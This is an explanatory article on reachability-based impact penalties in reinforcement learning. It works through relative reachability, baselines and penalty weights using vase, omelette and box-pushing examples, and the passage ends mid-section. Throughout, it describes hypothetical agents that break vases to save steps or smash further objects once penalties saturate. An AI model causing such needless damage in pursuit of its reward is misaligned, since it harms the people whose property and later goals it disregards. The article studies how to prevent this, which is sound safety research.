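# Irreversible Outcomes in Reachability-Based Impact Measures

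## The broken vase and the idea of an impact penalty

An impact measure is a number that estimates how much an artificial agent has changed its surroundings. AI safety researchers mostly use it as a penalty in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward, a score that designers assign to what happens. They subtract the penalty from the reward the agent earns for its task, which gives it a reason to avoid damaging other things while doing the task. Reachability-based measures, one family of impact measures, treat a change as large when the agent can no longer reach situations it could reach before. Researchers designed them to discourage damage that nobody can undo.

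The usual example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the straight line is shorter. This is not a malfunction, because the reward has no term for the vase, and a reward-maximiser will therefore break it to save any amount of time. Better training would not help either. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) defines side effects of this kind as those that would remain even if an oracle gave the designers the best possible behaviour for the reward they wrote.

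A designer who foresees that a robot might break a vase can attach a negative reward to breaking it. But the robot could do many other kinds of damage, as Amodei and colleagues point out (it might short an electrical socket or damage a wall), and nobody can list them all. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a set of small test worlds for safety problems, calls writing out every such rule "labor-intensive and brittle". A single general penalty for side effects, meaning changes to the environment that the agent's task does not require, is therefore appealing. Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher behind much of the reachability work, explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that the broken vase counts as a side effect because the robot could have gone around it.

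Amodei and colleagues give a rough statistical reason for counting change as such against the agent. People have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so a random disturbance is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. This reason covers any change, lasting or not. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that somebody may later want a different task done in the same room, such as putting flowers in the vase. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, focus on the designers' own mistakes. Designers can correct a bad reward once they see what it led to, but the correction does not bring back the equipment the robot has already smashed. Lasting losses interfere with both later tasks and later corrections, and this concern leads to reachability.

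### A room with forty-nine states

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, the standard formalism of reinforcement learning. The process consists of states, actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. A small room can illustrate all five.

A robot moves on a five-by-five grid with a vase on the middle square. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means the robot's square and whether the vase is intact. There are forty-nine states, twenty-five with a broken vase and twenty-four with an intact one, because the robot cannot stand on the middle square without breaking the vase. The actions are steps up, down, left and right. The transition function $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next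 state when the robot takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Stepping onto the middle square leads with probability 1 to a state in which the vase is broken. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the task score, such as 50 for reaching the far side.

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward of 50 is worth about 48.0 at the start if the robot takes the four-step straight path, and about 47.1 if it takes the six-step path around the vase. The detour lowers this value by slightly less than one unit, but without a penalty that difference is enough to make the robot take the straight path and break the vase.

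Krakovna and colleagues add an action called the no-op, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. When the robot in the little room takes the no-op, it stands still and the vase stays whole. The no-op lets designers work out what would have happened without the agent. Its meaning is clear in toy worlds, but "doing nothing" is much vaguer in the real world, as Krakovna conceded on AXRP.

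A transition is irreversible if the agent cannot get back to the earlier state afterward. No sequence of steps leads from any of the twenty-five broken-vase states to any of the twenty-four intact-vase states, but a robot in a room with an intact vase can always break it. Irreversibility depends on the actions in the model. If the robot could glue the vase back together, the damage would be slow to repair rather than permanent.

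### The penalised reward

With these pieces in place, the agent no longer receives $r$ alone at each time step. It receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state that the designers compare it with. The baseline might be the room as the robot first found it, or the room as it would now be if the robot had stayed idle. The choice of baseline causes a surprising number of problems. The deviation measure $d$ measures the difference between the two states. It is zero if the agent has changed nothing that counts, and it increases with the size of the change. It depends only on what the state description includes, so if the description omits the vase's condition, breaking the vase does not affect $d$. The penalty weight $\beta$ sets how heavily deviation counts against task reward. At $\beta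 = 0$ the agent again has no reason to avoid breaking the vase, and at a very large $\beta$ it does nothing that would make $d$ greater than zero.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017; text dated 2015) contains an earlier, similar formula, $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ represents the task, $R$ the impact and $\mu$ the weight. Other papers write the weight as $\lambda$. Lindner and colleagues find that most proposals in the literature combine a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight.

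### Eggs, and why designers set a price

Krakovna and colleagues compare the broken vase with the eggs broken to make an omelette. Both breakages are permanent, but an omelette requires broken eggs, while the robot can cross the room without touching the vase. Breaking the eggs is therefore not a side effect, as Krakovna (2018) explains in *AI Safety*, a plain-language article on the same work.

An impact penalty lowers the agent's reward for irreversible actions without forbidding them. Researchers who work on safe exploration, which means avoiding disasters while an agent is still learning, often use hard constraints instead, such as requiring that the agent never put its starting state out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues grant that constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid. As a general rule against side effects, though, a ban on irreversible actions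 rules out the omelette no matter how high the reward for it. A penalty should be large enough to outweigh the small gain from walking into the vase, but not the large gain from cooking.

How much room does that leave for $\beta$? Put the vase in the kitchen and suppose, with numbers picked for illustration, that $d$ counts broken objects and that the agent pays for each of them once. A three-egg omelette earns 50 if the robot takes a short cut through the vase and 48 if it walks round. Doing nothing earns 0. After the penalty, the careful way is worth $48 - 3\beta$ and the short cut $50 - 4\beta$. The careful way beats the short cut when $\beta$ is above 2, and it beats doing nothing when $\beta$ is below 16. In general, writing $V$ for the task reward and $D$ for the total deviation of each course of action, the designers need

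$$\frac{V_{\text{short cut}} - V_{\text{careful}}}{D_{\text{short cut}} - D_{\text{careful}}} < \beta < \frac{V_{\text{careful}}}{D_{\text{careful}}}.$$

Below this range the robot breaks the vase, and above it there is no omelette.

Inside the range, the robot behaves as it would under a rule allowing at most three breakages, so a penalty can act like a constraint. Lindner and colleagues note that one can read the weight as a Lagrange multiplier, the value at which the penalised problem and some constrained problem have the same solution. Amodei and colleagues had already suggested a limited "budget" of impact, which can't be zero if the robot is to make an omelette. Setting a weight instead of a budget means the designers don't have to know in advance how many eggs the recipe needs.

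The drawback is that if the reward for some task has no upper bound, then for any $\beta$ a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any breakage. Armstrong and Levinstein recognized this problem and asked for a bounded task term, with near-maximum performance not too difficult to reach, so that no enormous gain could offset an enormous impact.

### Choosing the weight in practice

The two ends of the range depend on how much a shortcut would gain and how much deviation the task itself needs, which designers usually do not know. The size of $\beta$ is also meaningful only relative to the units of the reward. Turner and colleagues show that multiplying every task reward by ten requires multiplying $\beta$ by ten to keep behaviour the same. They suggest reading $\beta$, loosely, as the designer's belief about how badly the stated reward might miss what the designer wants, which helps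 to interpret $\beta$ but does not give a value for it.

The common way to set the weight without this estimate is to start with one so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent completes the task. *Low impact agency* (2023) presents this as a safe method in principle, and Krakovna and colleagues (2020) likewise use the highest $\beta$ at which the agent still finishes its current task. The gridworlds of Turner and colleagues show the upper limit on the weight clearly. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and Turner and colleagues scale the penalty so that the agent's net reward is $1 - \lambda$. The agent never goes to the goal once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, but side effects begin to appear when $\lambda$ is small.

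Armstrong and Levinstein had described the same procedure and distrusted it. A designer might lower the weight for a million steps while the AI does nothing, and the next step might skip the safe region and lead to dangerous behaviour. Lindner and colleagues raise the same objection to any fixed step size. In the kitchen example, if the designer lowers $\beta$ from 100 in steps of 20, the robot is still idle at 20 and walks through the vase at the next value, 0.

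Smaller steps would fix that case, but not every case. Suppose the dish needs thirty eggs and the rewards are unchanged. The careful way is now worth $48 - 30\beta$ and the short cut $50 - 31\beta$. As $\beta$ falls, the short cut becomes better than doing nothing at about 1.61. The careful way does so only at 1.6, where the short cut is still the better of the two. The robot's first action is therefore to break the vase. The necessary damage is so large that a weight low enough to permit it is too low to prevent the loss of one more vase. Armstrong and Levinstein worried about an extreme version of this, in which the mere fact that a powerful AI has done something is reported and discussed, and affects policy and research. Every useful action would then count as high impact, and no weight would be safe.

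Choosing the weight has been easier in experiments. For each penalty in each of their small test worlds, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300, each roughly three times the last, and kept the one with the best average score over the final 100 of 10,000 training episodes. The score came from a performance function separate from the agent's reward, an idea they took from Leike and colleagues. The agent never observes this function, which measures what the designers really want, including safety. This is a fair way to compare penalties because each gets its most favourable weight. But it doesn't show whether a designer could find that weight without the hidden score, and Leike and colleagues say that designers have no access to such a function in real applications.

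### Two questions for any penalty

The first thing to check about any impact penalty is whether $d$ measures the damage, because no choice of $\beta$ helps if it doesn't. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose control system is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The penalty treats equal masses of harmless oxygen and a toxic by-product the same, so a high $\beta$ shuts the plant and a lower one leaves the risk of poisoning unchanged. A penalty can also miss permanent losses, for example if the agent gets a bonus for being able to return to its starting state. Once it breaks an egg, it loses that bonus for good, and as Krakovna and colleagues observe in the 2020 paper, setting the kitchen on fire after that brings no further penalty.

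The second question is whether registering the loss changes what the agent does. The easy case is a vase that is certain to break if the robot takes the straight path. Suppose the robot can brush past the vase with a one in a hundred chance of tipping it over. The expected penalty for breaking it is then a hundredth of what it was, but the time saved is the same. A penalty weight that kept the robot from walking through the vase may therefore not keep it from brushing past, on this trip or any later one.

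## How reachability turns a breakage into a number

To penalise irreversible damage, designers need a number for how far out of reach a state has become. Krakovna and colleagues use a function written $R(x;y)$, the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right].$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent takes to get from $x$ to $y$ under that policy, or infinity if it never arrives. The reachability discount factor $\gamma_r$ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and designers choose it separately from the $\gamma$ that discounts task reward. The expectation averages over chance, and the maximum selects the best policy for getting to $y$. $R$ is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if no policy can take it there. It also equals the highest reward the agent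 could expect if its only reward were a single point for arriving at $y$.

If the robot crosses to the far side of the five-by-five room by the six-step path, it leaves the vase whole. Going back the same way takes six more steps, so with $\gamma_r = 0.99$ the reachability of the starting state is $0.99^6$, or about 0.94. If the robot walks through the vase instead, the reachability is 0.

### Computing it one step at a time

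Nobody has to try out every policy to find the maximum. Krakovna and colleagues give a recursion that works backwards from the target:

$$R(x;y) = \gamma_r \max_a \sum_{z} p(z \mid x,a)\, R(z;y) \quad \text{for } x \neq y, \qquad R(y;y)=1.$$

The agent takes one step, lands in some state $z$, and does as well as it can from there. Each step multiplies the value by $\gamma_r$. A program can start with 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, then apply this rule to all states repeatedly. After the first pass, the states one step away have the value 0.99, after the second pass those two steps away have 0.98, and so on. If the vase is intact in the target state, the twenty-five broken-vase states stay at 0 however many passes the program makes.

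With $\gamma_r = 1$ the time taken no longer matters, and the function becomes the best available probability of ever arriving:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} P\left(N_\pi(x;y) < \infty\right).$$

The first version of the work, *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), proves that the discounted values approach this probability as the discount factor approaches 1. In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, the undiscounted value is either 1 or 0.

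The undiscounted recursion does not settle the values of the broken-vase states. It requires only that each state's value equal the best value among the states one step away, so any number shared by all of them works, including 1. The right answer is the smallest solution, 0, and *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the standard way to get it, which is to start the iteration from 0. A program that started from 1 would leave every broken-vase state at 1, as if the robot could mend the vase, and the measure would not penalize breaking it. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) gives a condition for a unique solution, which is that the process has no end components, or groups of states that the agent can stay inside forever. The broken-vase states form such a group, so the condition fails here. A discount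 below 1 makes the solution unique even then. With a discount of 0.99, for example, the shared value must equal 0.99 times itself, and only 0 does.

### Vases that glue can mend

The table below gives the reachability of the intact vase from the broken one in four made-up cases.

| What the robot can do | Undiscounted | $\gamma_r = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mend the vase with certainty in 20 steps | 1 | 0.82 |
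| Try once, taking 20 steps, with a 70% chance of success | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Try again at every step, with a 10% chance each time | 1 | 0.91 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The undiscounted function gives a vase that the robot can certainly mend the same score as one it never touched, even if the repair takes a very long time. The score is also the maximum when each attempt has only a 10% chance of working, because a robot that keeps trying will eventually succeed. The discounted function counts the delay as a partial loss. Both functions give an unmendable vase 0. Krakovna and colleagues write that a penalty based on the undiscounted function applies only to irreversible transitions, while one based on the discounted function also applies to reversible ones.

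Neither version accounts for negative reward the robot receives while making the repair. If the robot can reach a state in one step, but only by taking a large negative reward, that state still counts as almost perfectly reachable. Krakovna and colleagues noted this in 2018 and suggested adding a term for negative reward.

### Keeping the way home open

The most direct way to turn reachability into a penalty is to charge the agent for losing its way back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues call this deviation measure unreachability:

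$$d_{UR}(s_t;\, s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t;\, s'_t).$$

With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the robot that went around the vase has a deviation of about 0.06 from its starting state, only because it is six steps away, while the robot that went through the vase has a deviation of 1.

The idea comes from research on safe exploration, where the worry is usually that the agent will wreck or strand itself. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that a suitable policy can take the agent from any state to any other. An agent could then recover from every mistake, but real machines can't always do so. A crashed helicopter, for example, can't fly itself back to the launch pad.

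Moldovan and Abbeel restrict the agent to $\delta$-safe policies. A policy is $\delta$-safe if an agent recalled at a random moment can return to its home state with probability at least $\delta$. In a fully known world, that probability is the undiscounted reachability of home, averaged over the states where the agent might be when recalled. If the agent is unsure how its world works, they require a single return policy that works well enough across all the possibilities. Suppose two maps are equally likely, and the only way back leads up on one and left on the other. Both maps have a way back, but an agent that doesn't know which map is right has no return policy it can rely on. Moldovan and Abbeel also show by example that designers cannot get the same protection by forbidding unsafe states, because a safe policy and an unsafe one may pass through the same state.

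Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Moldovan and Abbeel replace $\delta$-safety with a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently. The agent may then reject some $\delta$-safe policies, but every policy it accepts is still $\delta$-safe.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested this constraint on a simulated rover exploring a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter places it could not leave. They scored each run by how much it reduced uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy. Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. With the safety level $\delta$ at 0.98 it scored 7,680, and at 0.70 it scored 35,975. A safety level of 1 was impossible on this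 terrain. The constraint improved exploration because a stranded rover cannot gather more information about the terrain.

A robot that breaks a vase can carry on working, so designers can't rely on the task reward alone to prevent the breakage. They have to add a penalty for the loss, and $1-R$ is a poor one when the task itself causes permanent damage.

### One vase or a hundred

The unreachability measure has a maximum of 1, and a single irreversible act is enough to reach it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. If the baseline is the room as the robot found it, the other ninety-nine vases add nothing to the penalty after the first breakage. Krakovna calls this the "what the hell effect", and the same failure occurs in the burning kitchen example.

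A baseline that moves with the agent helps a little. If the designers compare each new state with the one that would have followed from doing nothing at the last step, a second breakage makes a new baseline unreachable and adds another penalty of 1. But an action that smashes a hundred vases still gets no larger penalty than an action that smashes one. *Learning to Undo* (2025) has the same limit. It reduces the agent's reward for each action by $\lambda(1-\Phi)$, where $\Phi$ is an estimate of how reversible that action is, so every action with $\Phi = 0$ gets the same penalty of $\lambda$, whatever it destroys.

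In the Box environment, which Leike and colleagues adapted from the crate-pushing puzzle game Sokoban, an agent has to reach a goal with a box in its way. It can push the box but not pull it. On the short route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can't get it out again. On the longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. The agent's visible reward is 50 points for reaching the goal, minus 1 for every step. A hidden performance score subtracts a further 10 if the box ends in a corner, or 5 if it ends against a continuous wall. In the 2018 version, the short route earns a visible reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while the longer route earns 43 on both.

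A penalty on irreversible changes does not favour the long route here, because the state includes the agent's position as well as the box's. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can push it back only from the far side, which leaves the agent on the wrong side of the box. The box and the agent can therefore never both return to where they started. Both routes make the starting state unreachable and receive the maximum penalty, so the short route still scores two points higher.

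Krakovna and colleagues tested this with tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of the future reward it expects from each action in each state. They averaged over 20 random seeds and gave each penalty the best weight $\beta$ from the grid search already described. The agent with the unreachability penalty pushed the box into the corner under every baseline they tried. Its scaled performance was 0, the same as for an agent with no penalty. Because each penalty had its best weight from the grid, a badly chosen $\beta$ is an unlikely explanation.

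The first version reports a similar failure for a penalty of the form $1-R$, this time across a range of weights. Below a threshold weight, the agent always ended up using the corner, and above it, the agent's performance had not settled after 20,000 episodes. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues again found that rewarding reversibility does not prevent side effects when the task requires something irreversible.

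### Counting every lost state

The remedy in the 2018 work is to look at every state the agent might want to reach, and to add up the losses. Relative reachability is the average reduction in reachability compared with the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;\, s'_t) = \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \frac{\max\big(R(s'_t;\, s) - R(s_t;\, s),\ 0\big)}{|\mathcal{S}|},$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is how many there are. In a deterministic world without discounting, this is just the fraction of states that the agent could reach from the baseline and can't reach now. In the room with forty-nine states, a robot with an intact vase can reach all of them. Once the vase is broken it can reach only twenty-five, so breaking the vase costs 24/49, a little under a half.

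Taking the maximum with 0 prevents gains in reachability from cancelling losses. Krakovna and colleagues show why this is needed by comparing relative reachability with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. If designers penalised only a net fall in empowerment, an agent could destroy a dish of sushi, put a vase in its place, and incur no penalty, because it would have as many options as before. Relative reachability penalises the agent for losing access to the states with the sushi, and gaining access to states with the vase does not reduce that penalty.

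The appendix of the 2018 paper uses the example of a world with only two vases. It has four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. From the state with both whole, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach two of the four states (both whole and only the second broken), so the deviation is 1/2. Breaking the second vase as well makes one more state unreachable and raises the deviation to 3/4. (The first version used a sum instead of an average, so the paper's figure for breaking one vase is 2.) With discounting, the deviation for breaking the first vase becomes $(1+\gamma_r)/4$, which is 0.4975 at $\gamma_r = 0.99$.

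Another small model in the same paper compares a lasting loss with a delay. The agent can go straight to its goal in one step and break a vase, or go around the vase in two steps. Using the plain sum, the penalty is $1 + \gamma_r + \gamma_r^2$ for the direct route and $2(1-\gamma_r^2)$ for the detour. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, these are about 2.97 and 0.04. The detour's penalty reflects only the extra time the agent would need to get back to other states, and it vanishes as $\gamma_r$ approaches 1. Lowering the discount factor $\gamma_r$ makes delays count for more, and eventually the detour gets the larger penalty, so setting $\gamma_r$ too low can lead the agent to break the vase.

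In the Box environment, relative reachability distinguishes the two routes by how many states each one loses. Pushing the box to the right loses some states, including the starting state. Pushing it into the corner loses many more, because the box can never be anywhere else again. Krakovna and colleagues report near-optimal performance for this penalty, using the same learning method, number of seeds and search over weights as before. In the first version, the agent got the best possible hidden score, 43, for values of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 2. The largest workable weight was forty times the smallest, which gives a designer who has to guess a comfortable margin, though only in an environment with one object and one choice about it.

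The average also requires the reachability of every state from every other, which soon becomes too much to compute. The room needs $49^2 = 2{,}401$ values. Twenty vases, each either whole or broken, give about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the full measure is impractical for anything much larger than a gridworld. They suggest averaging over a smaller set of representative states, or giving credit for reaching a state similar to the target, which requires a way to measure similarity.

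### The falling price of a vase

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues required the penalty to grow as the agent does more irreversible damage. Relative reachability meets this requirement, since the penalty is 1/2 for breaking one vase and 3/4 for breaking two. The second vase adds only half as much as the first, but the requirement doesn't specify how large each increase should be.

The effect gets worse with more vases. The rest of this calculation is an extension of the two-vase example, not a result from the papers. Take $n$ vases, each whole or broken, with no way to mend any of them, and ignore the robot's position. There are $2^n$ states. With $k$ vases broken, the robot can still reach the $2^{n-k}$ states in which those $k$ are broken and the others are in any condition. The deviation from the undamaged room is then

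$$d_{RR} = \frac{2^n - 2^{n-k}}{2^n} = 1 - 2^{-k},$$

and the $k$-th breakage adds $2^{-k}$ to it. The number of vases in the room drops out.

Suppose that $\beta = 10$, that the agent pays for each breakage once, and that every broken vase saves it 1 unit of reward.

| Breakage | Penalty | Net gain from breaking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | −4 |
| Second | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Third | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.625 | +0.375 |

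Once three vases are broken, for whatever reason, the fourth is worth breaking, and so is every one after it. An agent that plans ahead can also gain by breaking the first three itself. The penalties for any number of vases total less than 10, so a robot that can save 1 unit on each of ten vases gains slightly by smashing all ten. Relative reachability has a ceiling, as unreachability does, but the agent approaches it gradually instead of reaching it at the first breakage.

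A common test for impact measures puts a robot in a room where it has already knocked over one vase and a second stands in its path. The robot should still walk round the second vase. The unreachability penalty with a fixed baseline fails this test, and relative reachability passes only if $\beta/4$ is greater than the value of the time saved, although published measures are usually thought to pass. With $\beta = 10$ and a saving worth 1, relative reachability passes because $\beta/4$ is 2.5, but with the same values it fails when three vases are already broken.

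Necessary damage also lowers the penalty for unnecessary damage. The three-egg omelette earns a reward of 50 with the short cut and 48 without it. When the deviation counted broken objects, any $\beta$ between 2 and 16 worked. With undiscounted relative reachability, breaking the vase after the three eggs adds only 1/16 to the deviation, so $\beta$ has to be above 32 to protect it. Breaking the three eggs adds 7/8, so $\beta$ also has to stay below about 54.9 or the robot won't make the omelette. With a fourth egg and the same rewards, the lower limit doubles to 64 and the upper limit falls to 51.2, so no $\beta$ gets the robot to make the omelette without breaking the vase.

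### What the count leaves out

The size of the penalty also depends on how many situations an object can be in before it breaks. Suppose an object has $m$ intact positions, which the robot can move it between freely, and one broken state. Breaking it loses $m$ out of $m+1$ states, so the penalty is $m/(m+1)$. For a plastic cup that could stand in any of ninety-nine places, the penalty is 0.99. For a painting screwed to the wall, which has one intact position, it is 0.5, however valuable the painting is. The penalty measures how many configurations the agent has lost, but people value things for other reasons.

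The relative reachability formula has no term for desirability. It gives the same importance to a tidy room, a room with the furniture upside down, and a room full of broken glass. Later descriptions of the measure can obscure this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which replaces the fixed penalty weight of related methods with one that adjusts during operation, describes relative reachability as penalising a reduced ability to reach "desirable states".

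Krakovna and colleagues recognised that people care about some states much more than others, and proposed giving each state $s$ a weight $w_s$:

$$d_w(s_t;\, s'_t) = \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} w_s \max\big(R(s'_t;\, s) - R(s_t;\, s),\ 0\big).$$

If every weight is $1/|\mathcal{S}|$, the measure is ordinary relative reachability. One suggestion is to learn better weights from human feedback, such as people's judgements of what an agent does.

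The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues suggests a way to interpret such weights. It models a possible later task as reaching some goal state, and $F(i)$ is the probability that the later task is task $i$. The paper makes all goal states equally likely and shows that in deterministic worlds the resulting incentives match those of relative reachability. A designer could instead give more probability to the states people are likely to ask for. Destroying a painting would then carry a larger penalty than breaking a cup if people will more often want a room with the painting in it.

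Weights can therefore correct the comparison between a painting and a cup. It is harder to correct the drop in penalty from the first broken vase to the second, and the natural choice of weights makes that drop steeper. In the two-vase example, if the state with both vases whole gets a weight of 0.7, because people like that room best, and the other three states get 0.1 each, the first breakage adds 0.8 to the penalty and the second adds only 0.1. With equal weights, they add 0.5 and 0.25. If designers put all the weight on the baseline state, the formula becomes $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, which is the unreachability penalty again. The 2020 paper makes the corresponding point that a reward based on future tasks reduces to a reward for reversibility when the only possible future task is to return to the starting state.

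Designers can make every breakage add the same penalty, but only with strange weights. In the two-vase world, they would give a weight of 1/2 to each state with exactly one vase whole and no weight to the state with both whole. Each breakage then adds 1/2 to the penalty. With more vases, any weight on a state with two or more of them whole makes the penalty for breaking those vases together smaller than the sum of the penalties for breaking each alone. People would more naturally say that they want a particular vase whole, whatever happens to the others, a goal that many states satisfy. Attainable utility, which *Low impact agency* places in the same family of measures as relative reachability, allows goals of that kind.

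Weights also require some of the work that a general penalty was supposed to save. Twenty vases, each either intact or broken, would need a table of about a million weights. Designers could learn the weights from feedback instead of writing the table by hand, but the weights can only reflect differences that the state description records.

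## Which state descriptions make a breakage visible

A reachability penalty cannot detect a broken vase if the state description leaves out the vase's condition. If the description is so detailed that no two moments ever match, the penalty applies to every movement and is no larger for breaking the vase than for walking away from it.

### One room described three ways

The following calculation is not from the papers, but it uses only undiscounted relative reachability, the average loss of reachable states. In this version, the vase sits on a ledge beside one square of the five-by-five room, and the robot breaks it by trying to step onto the ledge, so the robot can stand on any of the twenty-five squares whether the vase is whole or broken. The robot starts on the square beside the ledge, and the penalty compares the state after its first action with the state after a no-op.

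If the description contains only the robot's position, there are twenty-five states, and a robot that has broken the vase can still visit all of them. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore 0, whatever the penalty weight.

Adding a variable for whether the vase is intact doubles the number of states from twenty-five to fifty. The robot can reach all fifty while the vase is intact but only twenty-five once it is broken, so the penalty for breaking it is 1/2. There is no penalty for stepping away from the ledge, because the robot can step back.

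Now let the description also include the exact arrangement of the air molecules. Assume that every action, including the no-op, stirs the air in its own way, and that the air never returns to an earlier arrangement. The air is then a complete record of what the robot has done. If the robot acts three times and has five actions to choose from (four steps and the no-op), there are $1+5+25+125=156$ possible states, one for each sequence of actions so far. After a no-op, the robot can reach $1+5+25=31$ of them, counting the one it is in. After any other action it can also reach 31 states, but none of the same ones. Write $B$ for the set of states it can reach from the baseline, $A$ for the set it can reach from where it is, and $B \setminus A$ for the states in $B$ but not in $A$. The penalty is

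$$d_{RR} = \frac{|B \setminus A|}{|\mathcal{S}|} = \frac{|B|}{|\mathcal{S}|} = \frac{31}{156} \approx 0.20.$$

The size of $B$ depends only on the baseline, so the robot pays the same amount whatever it does, unless it does nothing.

| What the description contains | States | Cost of stepping away | Cost of breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Position and vase | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
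| Position, vase and air | 156 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Discounting does not help, because it only replaces the 31 with $1+5\gamma_r+25\gamma_r^2$ for every action. The unreachability penalty does not help either, since it is 1 for every action except the no-op. As with the chemical plant, no choice of $\beta$ helps. Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem for any environment that reacts strongly to small disturbances.

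This problem can arise even when the description doesn't go down to molecules. Suppose the room has a carpet on which every step leaves a permanent mark, and the description lists the marked squares. The robot can cross in four steps and break the vase, or in six and spare it. As a rough approximation, if we ignore the robot's position and treat each carpet square as another vase that can't be mended, $k$ permanent changes give a deviation of $1-2^{-k}$. The short cut makes five changes (four marks and the vase), for a deviation of about 0.97. The detour makes six, for a deviation of about 0.98. Breaking the vase now carries the smaller penalty, because the longer route marks more carpet.

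### As coarse as human values allow

Krakovna gave a rule for choosing the description on AXRP. It should be "as coarse as possible" while still capturing differences in the human reward function, meaning the function that gives how much people value each situation. If $\phi(x)$ is the description of situation $x$ and $r_H(x)$ is its value to people, the rule requires that

$$\phi(x) = \phi(y) \;\Rightarrow\; r_H(x) = r_H(y),$$

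and among the descriptions that satisfy this it prefers the one with the fewest states. The position-only description fails, because it gives a room with a whole vase and a room with a broken one the same state. The molecular description passes the condition but is nowhere near the coarsest that does.

Krakovna's own example is the colour of a vase. Suppose the vase is green, and the robot can paint it red but cannot remove the paint. Ignoring the robot's position, a description that includes colour has three states (green, red and broken), and the penalty is 1/3 for painting the vase and 2/3 for breaking it. Without colour there are two states (intact and broken), and the penalty is 0 for painting and 1/2 for breaking. For the same room and robot, the rule selects the description with colour if the owner prefers green, so the robot is penalised for painting the vase. If the owner doesn't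 care about the colour, the rule selects the description without it, so the robot can paint freely.

Needless detail also changes the penalty for a real breakage. If the robot can repaint the vase as often as it likes, the penalty for breaking it is 2/3 when the description includes colour and 1/2 when it does not, even if nobody cares about colour. Krakovna mentions on AXRP that the measure can use sets of states as targets instead of single states. With one target for an intact vase of either colour and another for a broken vase, the penalty is 1/2 under both descriptions. But somebody has to decide which states to group together, which is the same decision as choosing a coarse description.

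A harder case is a robot that smashes the vase and puts an identical one in its place. As long as the robot has spares, a description that records only "whole" or "broken" gives a penalty of 0 without discounting, which is right for a vase from a shop. If the owner's grandmother made the original, the owner values the two vases differently, so under the rule the description needs a variable for which vase is on the table. The states are then original, copy and broken, and the penalty for the swap is 1/3. A camera could not supply that variable because the two vases look the same, so the description would have to include where the vase came from.

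Read literally, the rule also allows descriptions that are too coarse for prediction. People may value a whole vase on a table and a whole vase near the end of a moving conveyor belt equally at this moment. But if the two situations share a state, the transition function cannot give a definite probability that the vase will be whole a minute later, and the Markov property fails. A usable description must therefore also keep enough detail for prediction, which can bring back variables that nobody values for themselves.

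Krakovna hopes that designers will not have to write the description by hand. A household assistant trained on tasks that people give it would probably develop internal features for objects and their properties, and designers could define the penalty over those features. She suggested this in 2021 but had not tried it and was unsure how practical it would be. One reason for doubt is that the agent may not develop features for things its training tasks don't involve. For example, a robot that has only carried boxes may have no feature for the condition of a vase.

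### Credit for coming close

Designers can also keep the detail and stop insisting on exact matches. In the first version of their work, Krakovna and colleagues define a similarity-based form of reachability, which rewards the agent for getting near a target state. It needs a distance $\delta(x,y)$ between states, which has nothing to do with the safety level $\delta$ of Moldovan and Abbeel. In the notation used so far,

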